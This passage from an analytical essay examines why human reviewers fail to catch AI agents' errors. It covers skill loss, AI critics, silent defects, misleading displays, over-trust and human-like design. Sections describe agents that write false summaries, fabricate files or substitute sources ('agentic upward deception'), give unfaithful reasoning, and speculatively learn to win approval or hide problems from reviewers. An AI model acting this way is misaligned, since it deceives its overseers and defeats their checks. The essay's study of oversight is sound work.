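Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on factories, power stations and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to supervise and to take over in an emergency. Manual skills fade without use, so the operator becomes less able to do the work needed in an emergency. That work is also likely to be harder than usual, because the machine has just failed at it.

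Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and still had those skills, which their successors would never acquire. She saw a further difficulty in asking a person to check a computer that the company had installed because it made better decisions. She analysed earlier research and practice and ran no experiment of her own, so her essay can't show how fast such skills decline or whether the same happens in office work.

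A study of doctors offers some evidence that established skill can fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight suspicious growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it (795) and the three months after (648). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 examinations.

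Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A doctor who finds fewer growths without AI is probably less likely to notice one that the AI doesn't highlight, although the study didn't test that.

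The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop, although the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors might also have searched less carefully because they had become used to help, and they could start searching carefully again faster than they could regain lost skill. The records can't be used to tell these explanations apart, and they cover only a few months.

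In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, and the other group averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

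The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Reviewers of an agent's code need this skill more than most others. The participants had never learned the library, so the trial shows a failure to develop a skill. Because the trial was randomised, it is stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy records, but it was small, covered only one library and quizzed participants straight after the work. The participants used a chat assistant, and they might learn even less from working with an agent that does the whole task.

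Participants' scores seemed to depend on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain concepts or asked follow-up questions about code it had written tended to score well, while those who handed the work over to it scored poorly. Participants chose their own approach, so the more motivated ones may have asked more questions. Still, the pattern counts against the idea that any use of AI prevents learning.

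The two studies point to different problems for an employer. A firm whose experienced accountants now only approve entries may have a few years before their skills noticeably fade, and regular practice could slow the decline. A firm that hires graduates straight into reviewing may never have anyone who can do the accounts unaided. The World Economic Forum article, an opinion piece with no data on lawyers, makes a similar point about lawyers who review AI-drafted contracts for two years and gradually become less able to notice what a draft has left out. Weaker skills plausibly lead to weaker oversight, but neither the colonoscopy study nor the coding trial tested this, because neither measured how many of an agent's errors people catch.

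### Can an AI critic make up for missing knowledge?

If a reviewer lacks expertise, a second AI system could point out the errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code and reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that it found more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also invented bugs. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. But these people could program, so they could look at the line in question and see whether the complaint made sense, which a non-expert can't do.

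Debate between AI systems seems more promising for non-experts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Two AI debaters that had read the story argued for different answers. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

The design made the judges' task easier in two ways. The judges lacked information but not skill, since any of them could have understood the story. The software also marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text, so the judges had some facts that neither debater could fake. In a dispute over tax treatment, both debaters could quote the law accurately and the judge might still not know which rule applied.

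An AI critic is most useful when it turns a specialist question into one the reviewer can settle. A reviewer who knows no contract law can still check a critic's claim that clause 9 of a contract refers to a missing attachment. But if the critic objects that the cap on liability is too low, that reviewer can't tell whether the critic or the agent is right.

Suppose a critic flags 80% of the payments firm's wrong actions and 5% of the correct ones. It would raise about 58 objections a day, eight of them justified. A reviewer who can't tell which are justified and accepts half at random would stop about four errors. One who accepts them all would stop eight but block about 50 correct actions, leaving the decisions to the critic. The reviewer could instead pass every objection to a specialist. At four minutes each, that would take the specialist just under four hours a day, compared with nearly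 67 hours to check all 1,000 actions.

This could be sensible, but the reviewer still has to trust the critic about everything it didn't flag. That trust is risky if the critic and the agent share blind spots, as systems with similar training may. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI arranged exchanges between its internal model and ChatGPT to help verify the proofs in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI was still confident in one proof that it later judged incorrect after feedback from experts.

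A critic's objections can also be wrong. In the Information Age article, the author, a mathematician, describes asking ChatGPT about one of the most prominent results among the 722 manuscripts. The chatbot called it "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. Either the manuscript or ChatGPT's verdict was mistaken, and a reader without the expertise to do that audit could not tell which.

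## What plans, summaries and passed tests hide from the reviewer

Even an expert with plenty of time can only judge an agent's work from evidence, and the agent usually produces most of that evidence. Auditors confirm a company's bank balance with the bank because the bookkeeper's figure could be wrong, but an agent's reviewer often has only the evidence the agent produced.

Reviewers usually judge an agent's work from a plan, a running trace, a final summary or a test result. Each of these can be accurate and still leave out an error the agent made.

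A plan describes what the agent proposes to do. It leaves out whatever the agent has yet to discover, as the plan for paying the cleaning company did, and the agent may not keep to it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described agents that make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere.

The running trace is a log of the agent's steps, often with screenshots and the agent's stated reasons. It records what the agent did, so the reviewer has to notice what it failed to do. For example, if the agent never asked a supplier to confirm a new account number, no line in the trace will show that the check was missed.

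The agent writes a short final summary when it finishes. The summary "Invoice matched to order and paid" could be true and still omit the change of account number.

A test result shows whether the work passed one check. A check that the payment equals the invoice total will pass even if the money goes to a fraudster. Software tests have the same limitation, because they run a program on a few chosen inputs and show nothing about the others. If the agent also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests.

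A silent defect is an error that no visible check or message reveals. To find one, the reviewer has to produce new evidence, for example by calling the supplier or running the program on an input nobody has tried.

### The shortcuts developers take

Reading everything an agent produces takes so long that experienced developers look for substitutes. Several of the 17 developers in the interview study treated the agent's plan as a reliable substitute for its work. One looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what the agent did in between. This works only if the agent followed the plan, and a reviewer can't tell that from the plan alone.

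Developers also treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. The argument is sound, but such tests are hard to write because someone has to anticipate every important way the code could go wrong, which is much of what a reviewer does.

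Other developers skimmed the names of the functions the agent wrote, or checked that its changes matched its stated reasons. One gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, though agents with shared blind spots can make the same mistake.

Some developers were far stricter, including one who read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly what the code did. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where an error would do little harm, so the shortcuts may be reasonable in many of the cases where developers use them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Interviews also can't show how many errors a shortcut lets through.

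### Silent defects in front of 36 programmers

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a laboratory with 36 participants, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's first solution to each task, so that every participant received two correct programs, two with a silent defect and two that visibly failed.

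Participants had to pass automated checks before handing in their work. The instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality. Both the correct programs and the silently defective ones passed. The visibly failing programs did not pass, and a comment explained what was wrong.

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds. The silent defect was that it ignored refunds, so if a member paid £50 and received £50 back, the total came to £50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have exposed this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. To find the defect, a participant had to try a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

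Participants readily recognised the visible failures, but found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), excluding one with no usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect unresolved (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, their average confidence was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for resolved ones, so it was a poor guide to whether a defect had been fixed.

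Dissanayake and colleagues use three terms to separate what people felt, did and achieved:

- Perceived oversight is a person's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the agent's work.
- Behavioural oversight consists of visible actions that seek evidence beyond the agent's initial output, such as inspecting the code, running extra tests or asking questions.
- Effective oversight means that the person identified and corrected the defect. This is the closest of the three to real oversight under the counterfactual test.

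Behavioural oversight was common. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. The researchers traced where each unsuccessful review broke down:

| Where the review broke down | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
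| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| **Total unresolved** | **43** |

Most of these participants tried to check, but their checks could not have exposed the defect. Asking the agent to "check the code" without naming a risk counted as a general check. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike, tested this and saw the program fail.

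Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so regular use apparently did not teach people what a passed check can miss. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the increase with skill fits the earlier evidence that reviewers need to know the field.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that longer checks find more. Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking. A firm that judged reviewers by their keyboard activity might therefore underrate its best ones.

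People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence when comparing the same person's work across tasks, but they revealed little about which people had checked more. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.9 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught the defect.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions had actually performed. Practice may explain part of the rise, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. A visible failure had at most a brief effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second figure comes from only six people,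 so it is weak evidence that vigilance fades that quickly.

The 39% average depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved the refund error 75% of the time, but only 8% noticed and fixed a program that wrongly merged two classes when one began as the other ended. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted making less effort for that reason. But a third of the programs had a silent defect, which should have made people more suspicious than a reviewer who sees one error in 100 actions. Because the researchers designed the defects to pass the checks, the study can't show how often agents' own errors pass them.

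### A clearer display, but no more errors found

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which the agents made their own mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lets a person follow and steer an agent as it browses the web and runs code.

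In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and used the existing display to supervise it. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several raised doubts about the agent's method but decided not to look further.

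The researchers then tested three shorter displays with participants who had to judge finished answers. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps, another was a written explanation linked to screenshots, and the third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the list. Each display was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

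When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a reasonable process can still contain a mistake in one of its steps. An agent might look up each ticket price, add the prices and compare the total with the price of the annual pass. If it used last year's price for one ticket, the flowchart of these steps would not show the error.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the requirements and assumptions to the full trace and highlighted the relevant passages. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

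| | Old display | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they identified an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because participants rejected fewer correct answers. The published averages imply that they rejected two with the old display and none with the new one, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each. But participants who missed an error felt surer that nothing was wrong when they used the new display.

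With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the 95% interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have evened out the results. The researchers prepared the new display by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong, so the display showed a green tick beside any requirement that the trace incorrectly reported as met. They suspect, plausibly, that these ticks made people more confident.

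### When the agent's account is false

Besides leaving out evidence a reviewer needs, a report can be false and give them evidence for the wrong conclusion. In the first Magentic-UI study, a participant used the agent to order food. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

Such mismatches can occur because a language model writes the summary. A bank's record of a transfer comes from the same software that moved the money, but an agent's summary is new text that the model generates from the request, the plan, the results of its tool calls and anything else in its context. If the purchasing system fails to respond, the model may still write "matched to order" because that was the planned result. The raw log would contain the failed request, but a reviewer who reads only the summary would not see it.

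Agents may also cover up failures in more elaborate ways. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, a paper by Guo and colleagues on agents that could not complete a task as asked. Some gave unsupported results, replaced unavailable sources with others or fabricated files. The paper calls this "agentic upward deception". "Deception" may not be the right word for a system whose intentions are uncertain, but a fabricated file can mislead the person who receives it whatever the agent intended.

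The reasons an agent gives for an action can be false too. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led to its behaviour. One developer in the interview study estimated that about 10% of the agent's explanations were wrong, and said that it sounded very confident even then. The study did not measure the true rate. Checking an agent's changes against its stated reasons is therefore a weak test, because the agent produced both and they can agree and still be wrong.

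### Could careless approval train agents to seek approval?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the errors a reviewer misses could also change future agents. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If they count an approval as a sign of good work, they may reward work that a tired reviewer merely found easy to approve.

Suppose a careful reviewer approves 98% of correct actions and 20% of wrong ones, while a careless reviewer approves 98% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones. Getting an action right then raises its chance of approval by 78 percentage points with the careful reviewer, but by only 18 with the careless one. Suppose also that a more confident summary raises a wrong action's chance of approval by ten points with either reviewer. With the careful reviewer, getting the action right raises the chance of approval nearly eight times as much as the summary does. With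 the careless one, it raises it less than twice as much. Training an agent to win the careless reviewer's approval would therefore put much more relative weight on presentation.

The full loop has five links, and the evidence for them varies:

1. *Reviewers become less careful.* Anthropic's test of approval prompts and the records of code review both point this way, though each has other possible explanations.
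2. *Their approvals reveal less about whether the work was right.* This follows from the arithmetic whenever the catch rate falls and the refusal rate for correct actions doesn't fall by as much.
3. *Developers use those approvals to train agents.* The evidence is indirect. Training on human feedback is common, and Mitchell and colleagues cite industry guidance on judging deployed agents by task completion and user disapproval. They do not show that any developer trains agents on clicks in approval prompts.
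4. *Training makes the agent's work easier to approve without making it better.* For agents, this is conjecture. The closest evidence is that people prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily, which would give training something to reward.
5. *Easily approved work makes reviewers less careful still.* The Magentic-UI studies offer some support, because people cited a reasonable process when they accepted wrong answers, and the new display made them more confident in their mistakes. But researchers designed those displays, and no training process had shaped them to win approval.

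Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and nobody appears to have observed all of it. It could arise wherever approval is easier to measure than correctness, even if the developer doesn't want careless reviewers.

They also speculate that an agent that could predict what its reviewer was unlikely to inspect might choose plans, explanations or timing that hid a problem. If this won approval, training on approvals could favour the behaviour, but that is also conjecture.

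Developers can weaken the third link by rewarding verified results instead of approvals. An agent that sent payments to the wrong accounts would then lose its reward, even if its summaries looked good. But if automated tests are the only verification, training can still reward code with defects that the tests miss. Developers are also replacing some human feedback with feedback from other AI systems. This would reduce the influence of tired reviewers, but it would also give attentive reviewers fewer chances to correct the agent.

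### Would fuller transparency solve the problem?

Developers could show reviewers everything the agent did. A complete log would expose the failed request behind a false summary, so reviewers would not have to take the agent's word. More evidence can help, as it did when Hossain and colleagues showed people the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps.

Those additions were short and directly relevant to the decision. A complete trace is long, and most of it concerns steps that went well. At 250 words a minute, the payments reviewer could read only 90 words about each of the day's 1,000 actions. If each trace were 1,000 words long, reading one day's traces would take nearly 67 hours. Some person or program has to shorten them, and the reviewer then depends on its choice of what to leave out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise report from their studies that a list detailed enough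 to reveal the errors overwhelms people, while a summary can hide those errors.

Full disclosure can fail even when there is little to read. The 36 programmers had a complete list of requirements and every line of a short program, which they could run as often as they liked, yet they left 61% of the silent defects unresolved. Many participants did not know which part of the information to question.

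A record of an agent's actions cannot fully show what it should have done. One participant in the Magentic-UI studies could check individual facts but had no way to tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly enough. Participants valued the list of assumptions because it alerted them to choices they might otherwise have missed. But the researchers wrote that list by hand. In an ordinary product, software would have to write it, and the reviewer could not tell from the list alone which assumptions were missing.

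Mitchell and colleagues say that better tools and more transparency are necessary but not sufficient. Explanations can be wrong, and reading one first may influence how a person judges everything else. A better display also can't give a reviewer more working hours or knowledge of contract law.

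## Over-trust in agents that have been reliable or seem human

A reviewer can have time, specialist knowledge and good evidence, yet not look at the evidence because they already believe the agent is right. That belief may come from the agent's past work, which helps predict its next action, though often less than the reviewer thinks. It may also come from the agent's name and friendly manner, which are not evidence of competence.

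### Trust, reliance and over-trust

Trust is an attitude, here the reviewer's confidence that the agent will get a task right, while reliance is behaviour, such as letting a payment go through unchecked. Over-trust means trusting the agent more than its reliability on the task justifies, so high trust is not always over-trust. A reviewer who is 99% confident in an agent that is right 99% of the time has judged it correctly, but one who is 60% confident in an agent that is right half the time trusts it too much.

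People's reliance on an agent often doesn't match their trust in it. A reviewer with a long queue may approve payments from an agent they consider mediocre, while another may trust the agent completely but check its work because the auditors insist. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot experiment in which clinicians, mostly nurses, judged AI recommendations on short written cases. On average, they trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper suggests they may have done so because a recommendation seemed plausible, saved effort or was hard to verify.

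In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong and some of it labelled as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it appeared to come from AI, but wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse whatever the label. A firm that surveys its staff and finds widespread scepticism about agents therefore learns little about how many errors they would stop.

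Over-trust can still make a reviewer miss many more errors. In the earlier signal detection example, a payments reviewer who knew that 1% of actions were wrong, and counted a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, caught 84% of errors. If they believed that only 0.1% were wrong, the same formula would raise their threshold from 1 to about 2.2, and they would catch 44%.

Over-trust is also different from approval fatigue, although both lead reviewers to approve requests without reading them. If an unfamiliar agent takes over partway through a shift, a reviewer who stopped reading because they trusted the old agent is likely to start reading again, but one worn down by hundreds of prompts probably won't.

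### What a good record is worth

Suppose a reviewer has checked 500 of an agent's payments and found no errors. If the checks were perfect and the payments were independent and similar, the agent's error rate is very likely below 0.6%. The reviewer is then right to trust the agent more.

An agent's record contains only the errors that somebody noticed. An agent that gets 1% of payments wrong will make about five mistakes in 500 payments, but a reviewer who catches 20% of errors has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong. Poor checking can therefore make an agent look reliable, which seems to justify checking it even less.

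An agent's next task may also differ from its earlier ones. Suppose that 900 of the firm's 1,000 daily actions involve familiar suppliers and four of these are wrong, while 100 involve new suppliers and six are wrong. The agents are right 99% of the time overall, but only 94% of the time with new suppliers. A reviewer who trusts them equally with both might spread 90 careful checks at random and catch an average of 0.7 errors a day. Using all 90 checks on new suppliers would catch an average of 4.3. If reviewers generally focused their checks in this way, the sixth premise of the earlier argument, that reviewers trust agents too much, would be false.

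In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were always correct in order to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much this early success contributed to their errors.

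### Doctors and an AI system that got worse

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine without heeding or seeking contrary evidence. Researchers first described this pattern of behaviour in aviation, and over-trust is only one of its possible causes.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment, and doctors then saw which patients recovered. Recovery did not depend on the classification, but the doctors gave the treatment more often to the "sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them. The same happened in a second experiment in which the treatment helped nobody.

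In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were still in the final year of medical school, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the system was 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of ten, then five, and finally none. In the last ten, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

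Participants answered 81% of the first block correctly. They would have scored 90% by always agreeing with the system, so they must have rejected some correct advice. In the last block, where the system was always wrong, they scored 58%. Each question had only two possible answers, so they caught 58% of the system's errors. Guessing at random would have caught about half.

Participants' average trust fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale while the system's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. A score of 3 means "neutral", so trust wasn't strong even at the start, but a neutral attitude to a system that is always wrong is still over-trust. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported that the system had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes.

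Half of the participants had to make their own judgement before they saw the AI system's answer, a cognitive forcing technique meant to make people think about a case before a recommendation can influence them. It did not improve their final answers. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, and the group that saw the system's answer first scored 65%.

People's first, unassisted judgements were about equally accurate in all four blocks, which counts against tiredness or harder recordings as the cause of the failure. In the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones. On balance, they gave up correct answers when the system disagreed.

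Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the system. Participants' confidence in their first judgements had detectably fallen by the third block, but their trust in the system had not until the fourth. The researchers call this finding exploratory, and the fact that one decline became statistically detectable before the other is weak evidence about cause. They also describe no step in which participants learned whether an answer was right. A hospital doctor might find out from a later scan, but a defect in an agent's work can stay hidden if it causes no visible failure.

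Other experiments support having people make their own judgement before they see an AI's recommendation. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, doing so helped trainee teachers resist bad recommendations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. The effect was particularly strong among physicians who first saw an explanation written by a language model.

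The form of the advice may explain the disagreement. The heart-sound system gave a one-word label, whereas a written explanation can draw a reader's attention to certain facts before they have looked at the case. Judging the case before seeing the advice would prevent that, but it would help less when someone isn't sure what they heard. The heart-sound experiment was also small, so the 13-point gap in its last block is too uncertain to show that judging first does harm.

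People can quickly lose trust in a system when they notice an error. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a system fail, even though it was performing within the expected range. Ten of the 57 studies it counted described over-reliance or related biases, but others found that clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted useful advice. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, discussed in the paper on nurses, participants relied little on AI overall and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. Over-trust is therefore common enough to plan for but far from universal, and it may persist most easily where errors are not visible.

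### Treating software as a person

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities such as understanding, intention or care to something non-human. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people apply social habits to computers without thinking about it. In one experiment they reviewed, people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked. Hardly anyone would say that a computer deserves politeness, so people can behave this way without believing that the machine has feelings.

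Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On Seeing Human*, proposed three reasons why people anthropomorphise. Knowledge about people comes to mind easily, thinking of an unfamiliar thing as human helps people explain and predict it, and lonely people look for social contact. The second reason fits AI agents well, because a reviewer who can't see why an agent chose a step can at least ask why a colleague would have chosen it.

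A well-written note is weaker evidence of care from an AI agent than from a human colleague. When a junior accountant writes a clear, courteous note about an invoice, that is some evidence of care, because people who write such notes have usually looked at the invoice. A language model can produce the same note whether or not it opened the file.

Suppose the payments firm runs two agents that take the same actions, make the same ten mistakes a day and report the same facts in different styles. One writes a plain log entry, "Account number changed. £4,200 sent." The other is called Robin and writes, "Hi Priya! I've changed the account number and sent the £4,200, so you're all set." If reviewers stop 40% of the first agent's errors and 30% of Robin's, the ten-point difference is the effect of seeming human.

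Robin's name and tone could lower the catch rate through over-trust only if they led reviewers to attribute understanding or care to the agent, this made reviewers trust its work more, and the extra trust made them check less. Any of these steps might not happen.

### What human-like design changes

People readily attribute human qualities to chatbots. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Everyone knew it was a chatbot, but 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike and 75% rated it conscious to some degree.

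These ratings may overstate what people believe. When participants described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 23% how fast it replied, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. A question about consciousness may have prompted many to agree with an idea they would not have raised themselves.

In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers varied the design. The most human-like version had a name and a human icon, wrote informally, varied its response time and showed warmth. The least human-like version had a robot icon and kept to the facts. People rated the first version about 0.4 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, but they did not rate it as more intelligent, competent or conscious.

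Participants also did not trust the human-like chatbot more than the other version. In a game with real rewards, they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the amounts were nearly the same for both versions. The experiment was large enough that an average difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely. Participants did write more to the human-like version, so its design affected their behavior.

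The average could hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with the human-like appearance but without the warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues present these differences as exploratory because some may be due to chance. Each comparison involved only about 100 people per version in each country, and they looked at several outcomes.

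By contrast, older research on machines with bodies links human-like features to greater trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had such features, and a robot study in which anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust and compliance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, whose chatbot discussed food in text, accept that voice, embodiment or high stakes might produce stronger effects than they found.

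How companies describe an AI product may matter less than the product's own manner. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites two studies in which anthropomorphic or trust-related wording did not change people's judgements of AI products overall. By contrast, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that presenting a model as a companion does change which mental capacities people attribute to it. However, believing that software has feelings does not necessarily lead people to believe it is competent at a task such as accounting.

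### Warmth, confidence and the word "I"

A human-like manner seems to affect reliance mainly through how competent people think the system is. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how warm an AI system was and how far it tailored its replies to the user. Participants said whether they approved an expert's opinion, talked with the system and decided again. In every version, between 38% and 44% switched from approval to rejection, so warmth made little difference to how many people the system swayed. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance.

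The same study found that people who knew more about AI relied on it slightly more. Training staff to understand AI may therefore not make them more cautious, although knowledgeable participants may have had good reasons to follow the system.

A human-sounding phrase can even reduce over-reliance if it expresses doubt, which gives people a reason to check the answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

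Such phrases help only if the agent uses them more often when it is wrong. If a payments agent added "I'm not sure" to every transfer, the reviewer would learn nothing from it, and they would be misled if the agent sounded certain about forged invoices. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that a language model's fluent, assured prose could strengthen automation bias by conveying more confidence than the answer deserves, but notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

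The effect of saying "I" without expressing doubt is harder to isolate, partly because chatbots say "I" so often. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted human-like behaviours in conversations with several chatbots. First-person pronouns were so much more frequent than other signs of personhood that the researchers plotted them separately. The ten-country study can't show the effect of any single cue because its human-like design combined many.

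Warmth might also cause problems by making a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to respond more warmly. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on safety-critical tasks. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. If a reviewer asked such an agent "this is the right account, isn't it?", it might say yes even if it was the wrong one.

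Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training itself caused much of the damage and the warm tone caused comparatively little. They trained models on the same kind of conversations but kept the original neutral replies. One version of Meta's Llama lost nine percentage points on a test of truthfulness whether the replies were neutral or warm. On several other tests, neutral training did more harm than warm training.

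Their results still suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy, even without further training. When they only instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised Llama's score on mathematics problems, perhaps because the long prompt also encouraged it to reason in steps. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. A firm that gives its payments agent a friendly personality should therefore measure the agent's accuracy again, because Robin and the plain agent may not make the same mistakes after all.

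### Agents that speak for a colleague

Some agents seem human because they represent a particular person. *From Role to Person* (2026) discusses "twin agents", which answer on behalf of a colleague and claim to reflect that colleague's knowledge and views. If Maria's agent writes "Maria is happy with the new account number", a payments reviewer who has come to trust Maria over ten years may extend that trust to the agent, which hasn't earned it.

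Errors also become harder to trace. If the message seems unlike Maria, the agent may have a poor model of her, or the reviewer may know her less well than they thought. The reviewer can't tell which from the message alone. Asking Maria would settle the question, but the agent is partly meant to make that unnecessary. The paper is conceptual and reports no measure of how many errors people miss, but anyone who has to approve an action based on such a message faces this difficulty.

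### Agents described as employees

Some firms now give agents job titles and put them on the organisational chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. In the preliminary draft of March 2026, 31% said their leaders presented AI as employees or teammates, and 23% said AI agents appeared on an organisational or workflow chart. The paper's example is an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which handles invoices, has a job description and gets monthly performance reviews, but can't release a payment until a manager signs it off.

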